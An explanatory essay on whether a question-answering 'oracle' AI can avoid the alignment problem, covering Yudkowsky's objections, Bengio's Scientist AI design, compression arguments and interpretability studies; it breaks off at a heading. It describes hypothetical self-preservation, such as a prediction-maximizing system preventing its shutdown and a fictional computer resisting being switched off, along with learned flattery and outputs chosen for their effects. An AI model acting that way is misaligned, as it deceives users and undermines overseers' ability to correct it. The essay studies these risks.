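# Can an AI that only predicts avoid the alignment problem, if predicting the world means modelling the agents in it?

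## What an oracle is, and what aligning it would mean

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, usually with a probability. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early argument about oracles took place.

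An oracle is appealing because, if it has no goals, its builders might be able to skip value alignment, the task of making a system's goals match what humans want. That task has turned out to be hard, partly because nobody knows how to write down everything humans want.

A banking regulator might ask such a system for the probability that a certain bank fails next month and get back 17%. Most of the debate about oracles concerns how the system produced that number and what happens once the regulator has read it.

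### Predictors, world models and agents

A predictor is a trained system that assigns probabilities to statements or observations. The kind of oracle discussed here has a predictor at its core. The regulator's question becomes the statement "this bank fails next month", and the predictor assigns it a probability. To do this it needs a world model, the part of the system that represents how the world is and how it changes. People often use the phrase for something close to a physics engine. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that an AI's outputs have consequences in human society as much as in the physical world, so a world model has to cover the social and mental worlds too. Whether a bank fails, for example, depends on its loans, on depositors who watch one another, and on a central bank that may or may not lend, and hardly at all on physics.

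An agent is a system whose outputs are selected for the outcomes they bring about. Suppose two systems each give a regulator a 17% probability that a bank will fail. The first derives the figure from the bank's loan and deposit data. The second is built to ruin the bank, and it outputs 17% because a figure that high will start a run. The regulator sees the same number from both. The selection can happen inside the system as it plans, or earlier, if its trainers kept the versions whose answers led to results they liked.

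Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into intelligence, affordances (what the system is able to do in the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal). An oracle can be as intelligent as its builders can make it. Its affordances are few, but they still matter, since a predicted number can start a bank run. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the oracle not being goal-directed.

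### From "Dreams of Friendliness" to Scientist AI

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early reply to the proposal, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described the oracle as an idea that people kept reinventing, generally with the remark that a system which only answers questions would need no goals. He answered that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what information to acquire, distil what it senses and pick one answer from an enormous space of possible answers. In his view, it also has to improve its own source code. Good answers make up a very small part of that space, so finding one takes a powerful optimization process, meaning a search that pushes hard towards some result. He thought people overlook this because telling somebody the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it relies on a brain and a watch that a great deal of optimization produced.

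The argument shows that something has to optimize, but it is less clear that the finished oracle has to. Yudkowsky had in mind a system that rewrites itself, whereas in a present-day neural network an outside training procedure does much of the searching. It is an open question whether the trained network is any more of a goal-seeker than the watch is. Yudkowsky claimed that getting an oracle to work the way its proposers imagine is itself a large problem in "Friendly AI", his term for AI that shares humane values. He did not claim that oracles were impossible.

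Four years later, Armstrong and colleagues took a more practical approach and analysed ways to control an oracle, including physical confinement, or "boxing", and choosing safe questions to ask. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues revived the idea as Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They acknowledged its likeness to the older oracles and offered it as an alternative to the agents that leading companies were working on. Earlier work had mostly assumed a finished superintelligence, with whatever goals it happened to have, and looked for ways to contain it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly new team, instead describes a plan to train the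 system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

### Three things that "aligned" can mean

People who disagree about whether an oracle needs alignment are often asking different things of it.

One standard for an aligned oracle is that it have human values. Such an oracle would consider the consequences of telling the regulator 17%, and might add a warning or decline to answer. Yudkowsky held this standard, writing in the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness* that the best possible oracle would check the distant effects of its answers and be able to withhold them. He then wondered how much safety an oracle would add for anyone who already knew how to build one like this.

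A weaker demand is that the oracle have no goals of its own. Nothing in it, or in how its builders made it, favours a world where the bank fails over one where the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

One can also ask that the oracle report what it believes, where "belief" means only the probability that its internal state encodes. This is harder to secure than it sounds. A predictor trained on analysts' notes may become excellent at predicting what an analyst would write about the bank, but analysts have reasons to write more favourably about banks than they believe is warranted. Bengio and colleagues make the same point with the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". The training data establish only that somebody wrote it, and a predictor can be perfectly calibrated about who writes such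 sentences without its predictions showing whether the sentences are true.

An oracle can meet one of these demands and fail another. An oracle with human values might lower its answer to 2% to prevent a panic that would hurt depositors. An oracle with no goals might still give the regulator the polite analyst's figure while its internal state encodes a much worse one. A third oracle might report its beliefs faithfully and still have goals. One commenter in 2008 imagined a system that aims to maximize its count of verified correct predictions. It would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then make no more predictions.

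Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A calibrated predictor's 17% forecasts come true about 17% of the time. An honest predictor's outputs depend only on the prior, the model class and the data, not on any preference about an answer's effects. The definition covers both accuracy and the absence of goals, but an honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor. They discuss separately whether the outputs match what the network internally represents, and say they have only partly dealt with that question.

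The dispute is over whether an oracle can be free of goals and truthful about its beliefs without also having human values. If it can, its builders may be able to set aside the hardest part of alignment, at least while they build the predictor. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that they can't, and that each clever way around the problem leads back to it in a less obvious form.

### How evidence fixes a probability

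The case for a goal-free oracle leans on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. For a hypothesis H and data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable the data were overall.

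The regulator's 17% could arise like this (the figures are invented). Of 10,000 similar banks, 100 fail in a given month, so the prior is 1%. Suppose depositors then withdraw a tenth of one bank's deposits in a week. Withdrawals like this occur at 60% of the banks about to fail, or 60 banks, and at 3% of the 9,900 that will survive, or 297. So 357 banks show the warning sign, and 60 of them, or 16.8%, fail. The withdrawals are 20 times as likely at a bank about to fail as at one that will survive, but the posterior is still well below one half because so few banks fail.

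A general oracle has to do this with whole theories of how its data came about. One theory might say that the bank is hiding losses, another that a false rumour frightened its depositors. Each gets a prior, each gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data, and the answer to a new question is the average of the theories' answers, weighted by their posteriors:

P(failure | D) = sum over theories T of P(T | D) × P(failure | T, D)

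The prior and the data fully determine this probability, so a system that computes it exactly cannot choose one answer over another for the sake of its effects. Bengio and colleagues base much of their argument on this. They also acknowledge that a real neural network only approximates the posterior, and the approximation leaves room for such a choice. The choice of prior matters too, because it determines which theories are considered and how much weight each one gets.

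### Prediction as compression

Another way to score a predictor is to give it a penalty of −log₂ p bits when an event to which it assigned probability p happens. Imagine a sender who reports events to a receiver in zeros and ones, where both have a copy of the predictor. They can agree on short codes for events to which it assigns a high probability and long codes for the rest. Short codes are limited in number, and the best arrangement gives an event of probability p a code of about −log₂ p digits. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and 10 bits for one in 1,024. Probabilities of successive events multiply, so their penalties add up.

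Of the 357 banks with heavy withdrawals, 60 failed. A predictor that ignores the withdrawals and gives every bank a 1% chance of failure scores 6.64 bits for each failure and almost nothing for each survival, about 403 bits in all. A predictor that gives every bank a 16.8% chance scores 2.57 bits per failure and 0.27 per survival, about 233 in all. The better prediction gives the shorter description of what happened. If the predictor has to give every bank the same figure, 16.8% is the best choice, because a higher or lower figure would increase the total.

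That changes if the trainers alter the score. Suppose they count every failure twice, because a missed failure embarrasses them more than a false alarm does. The best figure is then 120 divided by 417, or 29%. Bengio and colleagues treat this doubled weight as a preference, while plain scoring by probability carries none. The preference only biases the answers and involves no plan, but it shows how a goal can get into a predictor through the scoring alone.

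Stating a theory takes bits too. Worden subtracts the information content of a theory from that of the data it accounts for, and holds that the theory deserves belief only if the result is positive. This still leaves open where the priors come from when the theories can be anything. The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what generates the data, and gives each one a weight of two to the power of minus its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight, and no program, however strange, starts with zero.

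An exchange in the 2008 comments shows how much this matters for oracles. A commenter named Shane proposed a system that takes in data, updates one huge probability distribution and halts. He wrote that it would want nothing and would be "just a really fancy version of GZIP", a common program for compressing files. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that the compressor searches through arbitrary programs, and that the best predictor among them predicts well because it contains a self-improving AI. Shane granted that running arbitrary programs could be a problem. He suggested instead something like an advanced form of context tree weighting, a fixed statistical method that predicts the next symbol from the ones just before it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, since it would hardly be an oracle if it couldn't. Shane guessed that plain context tree weighting could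 not, and accepted that his machine might fall short of a true oracle. Nobody in the thread proved anything, but the trade-off they arrived at has lasted. A predictor that can consider a wider range of hypotheses can explain more, but it is harder to say what those hypotheses contain.

### Three positions and five questions

Critics of the oracle idea argue that a system cannot predict a world full of agents without representing those agents and their goals, and that this raises the alignment problem. Defenders argue that a predictor can represent any number of goals as facts about the world without having any itself, provided that nothing in its training depends on the effects of its answers. Others argue that the predictor may well have no goals, but that using it still requires value judgments, because somebody has to decide what to ask, which answers to release and what to do about them.

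They part company over five questions:

1. Does a system trained to predict agents come to behave like the agents it predicts?
2. Can agents that figure inside a predictor's hypotheses bias its predictions?
3. What should an oracle answer when the answer itself changes the outcome, as when a published 17% starts the run that sinks the bank?
4. Can training for prediction alone produce a system with hidden goals?
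5. How much could anyone guarantee by inspecting the inside of the model, and would the inspection itself require an oracle that is already safe?

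## The argument that predicting the world requires models of agents

A bank's fate depends mostly on what people do. A predictor that leaves these people out will predict badly, and one that includes them has to represent what they want and how they go about getting it. Critics of the oracle idea build on this. In its strongest form their argument runs as follows:

1. Good prediction is compression. A system that predicts data well can describe them in few bits.
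2. Agents produce much of the data, including almost all text.
3. The shortest account of an agent's behaviour names its goals and how it plans to reach them.
4. A strong predictor of the world therefore contains goal-directed computation.
5. That computation may affect the predictor's outputs.
6. To show that it doesn't, the builders need an examiner they can trust.

If every step holds, the builders of an oracle face an alignment problem even though they never meant to build anything with goals.

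### From prediction to compression

The link between prediction and compression is well tested. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. Chinchilla shrank image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It shrank speech samples to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for audio.

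The full compressed length also includes the bits that describe the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that these bits become negligible once the model has compressed enough data. Turning compressors into predictors is harder. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), predictors built from compression programs perform poorly compared with modern language models, and the equivalence holds only between good language models and a restricted class of "monotone" compression schemes. The critics' argument only requires that predictors can be turned into compressors.

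The critics still have to assume that training finds a compact account of how people behave, rather than a patchwork of special cases. A predictor can compress its data into short codes without being simple itself, and seventy billion parameters leave room for a great many special cases.

### A walker with eight possible goals

An invented example shows why a compact account of people's behaviour might involve goals. A predictor watches people walk across a town whose streets form a grid. Each person takes 20 steps, making one of 4 moves at each step, and is heading for one of 8 places.

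Without a model of goals, the predictor assigns equal probability to the 4 moves. Encoding each step then takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the 20-step path takes 40 bits.

With a goal model, the predictor first spends log₂ 8 = 3 bits on stating where the walker is going. It works out the best route and gives the next move on that route a probability of 0.95, dividing the other 0.05 equally among the remaining three moves. If the walker follows the route for 19 steps and departs from it once, the steps cost

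19 × (−log₂ 0.95) + (−log₂ (0.05 / 3)) = 1.4 + 5.9 = 7.3 bits

The whole path takes 10.3 bits to describe, which saves 29.7. The description must also include the planner, the code that turns a map and a destination into a route. If the planner takes 3,000 bits, the total saving exceeds its length after 102 paths.

This comparison makes the planner look too good, because treating all moves as equally likely is a weak alternative. A lookup table is a better one. If the town has 100 squares, a table that lists the usual move from each square for each of 8 types of walker takes 100 × 8 × 2 = 1,600 bits. It predicts just as well as the planner with about half as many bits. Its 8 types happen to correspond to 8 destinations, but the table does no planning. In a second town with different streets, however, the table is useless. The predictor needs another table, which brings the total to 3,200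 bits, while the same planner still works if it gets the new map. Planning is worth the extra bits when situations vary, and the situations that a general oracle has to predict vary enormously.

So training for short codes can favour a predictor that contains a planner, but it doesn't follow that the predictor is pursuing a goal. The planner takes a destination as input and returns a route, much as a navigation app does, and the predictor turns the route into probabilities. A predictor can contain a compact description of an agent without containing a running agent that controls its outputs.

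### When a goal is the shorter description

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tested when goals give the shortest account of a path, using a setup close to the walker example. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and scored each path under two kinds of description. One treats the triangle as a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. The other treats it as an "agent" that heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The scores below are converted from the paper's natural-logarithm units into bits, and a lower score means a better description.

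| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

An agent description fits some behaviour better than a device description does, and other behaviour much worse. A simple reflex, for example, describes the wall-follower far better than a goal of avoiding walls. Which description is better also depends on which devices and goals the experimenters allow. Orseau and colleagues note that under the universal prior, which admits every program, the device description can be longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that turns goals into behaviour. The 3,000-bit planner is one such interpreter.

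They also discuss AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its policy network can play at a high level by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. So a goal can be the best short description of a system that does no planning. But predicting the next move from that description takes a lot of computation, because the predictor has to work out what a strong player would do. Measuring only the length of the description leaves this computation out. A real network has limited computation for each prediction, so it may do better with a collection of rules of thumb.

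There is some evidence that people's behaviour, too, can often be predicted from their habits. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that one can predict how a pedestrian will use a crossing without knowing their destination. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that could explain what someone has done so far, weights the programs by Bayes' rule, and runs the most likely ones to predict the next action. In tests in a grid world and a simulator of household robots, ROTE outperformed other methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals and then plans from them, by as much as 50%. In a further study with human players, it predicted their moves about as well as other people did.

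The grid-world test somewhat favoured ROTE, because the researchers had written its ten agents as small programs. That doesn't explain the results for the household robots or the human players. But many of the scripts still have an aim built into them, such as the paper's example of a script for bringing toys to chairs. Scripts seem to replace the elaborate inference of beliefs and desires more than they replace goals, and they do so best for routine behaviour. Somebody hiding a bank's losses from an inspector is not following a routine, and the critics' third premise looks much stronger for people like that.

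### Storing a goal, planning for it and acting on it

Even where the premise holds, "contains goal-directed computation" can mean several things.

A predictor may simply store facts about goals, such as that a certain walker is going to the station, as an encyclopedia does.

A predictor may also compute what a planner would do. To predict how someone will walk to a station, it searches a map for the best route. This is real optimization, but the destination is an input that changes with the walker, and the predictor uses the result to forecast what the walker will do.

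Finally, the predictor may choose its outputs to serve a goal, and only in this case is it an agent itself. For example, if the walker reads the forecast before setting out, the predictor might name the market rather than the station because that forecast will send the walker to the market.

The compression argument shows at most that a predictor will work out what another agent would plan. The next premise, that this computation may affect the outputs, is then true but harmless, because the predictor works out the plan in order to make the forecast. A forecast that depends on its own effects would be dangerous, but nothing about short codes implies that a predictor will make one. It might do so because it comes to behave like the agents it models, or because agents inside its hypotheses bias its predictions, but each of these claims needs a separate argument.

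### What researchers find inside predictors

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models trained only on text learn to infer the beliefs and aims of the people who wrote it. He based this on a handful of early findings. Researchers have since studied the internal workings of language models in much more detail.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They then asked Llama-3-70B what one character believes a container holds. To find out how the model reaches its answer, they ran it on two stories and copied its internal state at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first. The right answer was coffee in the first story and tea in the second. When they copied the state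 from beyond layer 56, the answer to the first story changed to tea in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to beer, the other drink in the first story, which had the same position in the order as tea had in the second. So the state in those layers encoded the drink's position in the story, and the model retrieved the drink itself only in later layers.

The experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so it explains how the model tracks beliefs when it succeeds. It also shows how little tracking a belief can involve. The mechanism stores what Bob thinks and doesn't need to simulate Bob or his desire for coffee.

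A goal is one of many hidden facts that a predictor can infer from what it sees. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies a model's running estimate of the hidden state of whatever process produces its input. The experimenters changed this estimate inside the model and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Part of the estimate coincides with the model's next-word probabilities, and that part alone could have produced the effect. So they also changed the estimate in directions that leave those probabilities unchanged, and still found a distinctive effect on the model's internal state. The work concerns hidden processes in general, not people's minds.

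Other researchers look for a model's representations of its user's traits. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) applied probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested for these representations during the user's introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds of conversation. They trained the probes on the models' activity after a sentence that began "I think the", followed by the trait. This method gives better evidence that a model can infer a trait when prompted than that it keeps track of the trait unprompted.

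Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) ran the most telling experiment for the oracle debate. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they trained networks from scratch to predict the next move of expert agents. The experts, which either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, had to visit coloured locations in a certain order. The data contained no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading. Probes could still decode the agent's current subgoal from the grid-world network, and their confidence rose as the agent took more steps.

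The researchers then froze the network and inserted a small controller halfway through it. The controller changes the network's internal activity from e to e + Ue, where U is a matrix. They trained one controller per subgoal on further examples of expert behaviour. When a controller was switched on, the network's predicted moves led to that controller's subgoal. Switching the controllers on in the right order let the network complete, with a high success rate, tasks that were longer than any in its training and combined subgoals in new ways.

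Before the change, the network represented whichever goal the evidence pointed to, but afterwards it produced moves towards a goal the experimenters had chosen. Defenders of oracles can correctly reply that somebody had to add the controller, but one matrix per subgoal is a small addition. The probes could detect the subgoal from the middle of the network to its end, while the controllers worked best in the middle. An examiner should therefore consider that the place where a goal is easiest to detect may not be the place where it steers behaviour.

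Probes have two other weaknesses. First, a probe may find information that the network never uses. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work, researchers test for this by removing the information and measuring whether the network's performance changes. Second, a powerful probe may compute the answer instead of reading it from the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against this when looking for the plans of a language model that is itself moving through a grid. Its decoder, trained on 3,000 paths and tested on 300, must output all ten moves of a plan at once, so it has little opportunity to work out each move from the one before.

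### Agents need world models, which is the converse

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This theorem can look like a proof of the critics' case.

Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. Goals consist of subgoals that the agent has to complete in order, and the depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

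√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.075.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot pushes a door that opens with some unknown probability. The robot succeeds if it first presses a green button and the door then opens at most k times in n pushes, or if it first presses a red button and the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. An observer raises k until the robot changes buttons, and that value of k divided by n is roughly the probability that the door opens.

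In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of the method tested by Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The theorem doesn't cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities through its behaviour.

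So far the inference runs from agents to world models, but the critics need the reverse. Richens and colleagues explain why the two directions differ. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. Their theorem derives the world model from behaviour and a goal. Each inference needs two of the three, so a world model alone determines neither a goal nor any behaviour.

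Richens and colleagues do make one point that supports the critics, which is that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. A strong oracle therefore already contains most of the parts of a strong agent.

### The claim that agency is convergent

Some critics go further and claim that agency is convergent, meaning that a capable enough system will be an agent whatever task it was trained on. They argue that agents are a very general solution to problems, so training for ever more capability is likely to produce one. Answering hard questions also requires learning, and learning efficiently requires a system to have some model of itself. An oracle asked about a bank may have to recognize that it knows too little about the bank's property loans and work out how to learn more. The critics think this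 is close to recognizing that it could answer faster with more computers, and they doubt that anyone could train a system to do the first but not the second.

The usual reply is that a system can know a fact about itself without acting on it. An oracle might represent that more computers would help it, yet have no mechanism that makes it try to get them.

Nobody has proved the convergence claim, and the theorem about world models doesn't support it. The networks that Kobayashi and colleagues trained count slightly against it, since they learned to represent a range of goals without acquiring one of their own. But those networks were small and only had to predict the next step in toy worlds. The claim is much more plausible for an oracle that must plan its own investigations, which is much closer to what the critics have in mind.

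### How much behaviour reveals about goals

The critics' third premise also assumes that there is a definite goal for the predictor to find. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an observer can't separate what an agent wants from how it plans by behaviour alone. Someone who walks to the station may want to be there and plan well, or may want to avoid it and reliably pick the worst possible move. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the paper also shows that false pairings of goal and planning method can be about as simple as the true one. An observer has to add assumptions about what people want that don't come from the data.

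This matters little for predicting the walker's next ordinary trip, since both accounts forecast the same steps, but it does matter when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies that case. It makes prediction easier by assuming that the agent is competent and that observers know what it is trying to maximize. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A leaves 60% of patients healthy and treatment B 40%, and the records also include each patient's blood pressure. The AI then gets new patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at the better level.

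Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both reproduce every figure in the records. In the first, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second, and its past behaviour doesn't reveal which. If the observers know only that something has changed, and not how, they can't rule out any decision.

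The observers can infer even less when the AI maximizes something other than the official measure of health. If they know nothing about how the two measures are related, they cannot infer anything from its behaviour about what it will do with the new patients. If the AI's own measure indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the official one does, they can still infer something, but the most that A could fall short of B, in the AI's own estimate, rises from 0.4 to 0.64 out of a maximum of 1.

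A predictor of people is therefore likely to end up with many possible goals for each person, each with a probability, and to be least reliable when people face something new. Anyone who observes an oracle from outside has the same difficulty, because a long record of accurate answers about banks is consistent both with an oracle that has no goals and with one whose goals have not yet favoured a false answer. The critics therefore conclude that an examiner has to look inside the oracle.

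## The case that a predictor can model agents without having goals

Accurate answers can't show whether an oracle has goals, so defenders of goal-free prediction argue from its training. If nothing in the training favoured one outcome in the world over another, they see no reason to expect the oracle to favour one, even if it has learned to predict many scheming agents.

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in their 2026 safety case for the Scientist AI, which the Montreal non-profit LawZero is developing. They distinguish between honestly predicting agents and making predictions to influence outcomes. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank's treasurer will falsify next month's accounts. To answer well, the predictor may have to work out what the treasurer is hiding, which auditor he fears and which lie would serve him best. An answer of 40% is still an honest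 forecast if the figure depends only on the evidence. The predictor would be deceptive only if it gave 40% because of what the regulator would do on reading it.

The defenders therefore accept most of the critics' argument, including the claim that a strong predictor contains goal-directed computation. They deny that this computation determines the outputs. To defend that, they need to explain where an AI's goals come from. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio names two sources in present-day models. Developers first train a model to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, so the patterns it reproduces carry those goals. They then train it by trial and error, which makes behaviour more likely if raters or automatic checks reward it. Afterwards the model keeps behaving as though the rewards were still coming. One familiar result is flattery, which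 models learn because raters often score a pleasing answer above a true one.

The Scientist AI is designed to counter both sources of goals. LawZero explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", and that its training never rewards it for the real-world effects of its answers. Critics who think agency is convergent would reply that capability itself is a third source of goals.

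### The three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the design, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which it calls the three pillars of agency. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI makes the same division. A weighing scale has almost no affordances, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers a win to a loss. Prediction doesn't require such a preference, as the laws of physics show. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree, and a simulator based on those laws would predict the fall without preferring any outcome.

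Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances greatly reduces the danger. An oracle needs intelligence to be useful, so they limit the other two. An intelligent system with goals can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. In practice neither limit is complete, since people still read an oracle's answers and nobody can yet confirm by inspection that a large network has no goals. Limiting both gives some protection if one limit fails.

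The overview also explains why the designers don't simply use a language model. Such a model isn't goal-directed when it predicts human text, but the text people sample from it often is, especially after a prompt that sets up a goal, because it imitates human authors who were pursuing goals.

### From raw text to records of who said what

The pipeline starts with epistemic contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is true. Even when a sentence is false, it is true that a certain source produced it at a certain time. For example, Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

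Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and the date. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation becomes a communication act, including even well-accepted scientific theories.

Suppose a ship's computer in a novel tells the crew, "I must not be switched off." Ordinary training on this text makes a language model more likely to produce such a sentence in similar contexts. If a company then deploys the model as a chatbot that refers to itself as "I", the model can produce the sentence as a statement about the chatbot.

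The Scientist AI's training data may contain only valid statements, which are definitely true or false. Orla's sentence isn't valid, because it doesn't specify who "I" is and "must" expresses a demand. The contextualized record would be something like "In a novel that A. Writer published in 2019, the ship's computer Orla says, 'I must not be switched off.'" This record is true, and learning it gives the system no reason to make the demand itself.

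If somebody flooded the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the raw text would become more likely to say so too. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a model trained on the contextualized version would learn more about the people who write such pages, but would not necessarily become more likely to agree with them.

### Training towards the posterior

The second component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is P(y | x, D), the posterior probability of y given the context and the whole contextualized dataset D. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact depends on others, and gives shorter programs more weight. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query, and contrasts it with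 a copy of a human scientist, which would also have the scientist's biases and agency.

Training minimizes a loss that must be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement because nobody can compute the posterior for such a dataset and compare the Predictor with it directly. They propose reducing the loss by removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities and between those probabilities and the data.

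From the records alone, the Predictor would mostly learn who says what, but an oracle has to estimate what is true. Another component, the Explainer, therefore responds to each query by proposing statements about hidden causes that might help explain the matter, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Whenever a query involves somebody's claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. The Predictor then has to estimate how likely x is, and how well its truth would explain the claim, even in fields where the data contain hardly any direct measurements.

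The Explainer also helps with answering. Suppose the regulator asks whether a bank that has just lost a tenth of its deposits will fail this month, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the bank is hiding losses on its property loans". With invented figures, the Predictor gives this a probability of 30%. It gives the bank a 50% chance of failing if the statement is true and a 3% chance if it is false. The answer is the weighted average:

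0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.171

When there are many hidden causes, the sum is too long to compute, so the system samples a few sets of causes and averages the results. It can return the statements along with the 17%, so the regulator can see what the figure depends on.

Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator, hold only the Predictor to a strict standard of neutrality. The Explainer may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor judges them. The Explainer's choice of statement doesn't affect the weighted average if the Predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent, but it can if they aren't. Suppose the Predictor gives 10% when asked directly about the bank and 17% by way of the hidden losses. An Explainer could then raise the answer by mentioning the losses or lower it by leaving them out. The training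 is supposed to remove such inconsistencies, and the Explainer's freedom is safe only to the extent that it does.

### What the system should answer about being switched off

Once Orla's sentence is in the data, people can ask the system several questions related to it. The answers below come from applying the design's rules to the invented novel.

| Statement put to the system | What it should return |
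|---|---|
| "The novel contains the sentence 'I must not be switched off.'" | Almost 100% |
| "In the next chapter, Orla resists when the crew try to switch her off." | A high figure, perhaps 90%, since stories like this usually go that way |
| "I must not be switched off." | No probability until somebody restates it as a claim that is true or false |
| "Switching off this Predictor tonight will injure someone." | Whatever the evidence about its use supports, which the novel leaves unchanged |

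The last answer follows from Bayes' rule. A novelist is equally likely to write Orla's line whether or not switching off a particular real machine would hurt anyone, so the line doesn't change the probability of harm.

The same words can be strong evidence when they come from another source. Suppose a hospital engineer writes in a maintenance log that a controller must not be switched off. Before reading the entry, the system assigns a 1% probability that switching off the controller would injure a patient. If engineers are 50 times as likely to write this about dangerous cases as about harmless ones, the entry multiplies the odds by 50, from 1:99 to 50:99, or a probability of about 34%. Because the system has a record of who is speaking, it can give weight to the engineer's warning and none to Orla's.

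The design can still predict what agents will say. Bengio and colleagues argue that one can in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities from the contextualized form by asking how a given text continues. Predicting Orla's next line then means answering a question about a novel. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse all questions about how agents behave, to prevent misuse such as asking how an expert chemist would make a drug. Taken literally, this would also stop the public from asking whether depositors will panic, and questions like that are much of what people want an oracle for.

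### The scaffold and the guardrail

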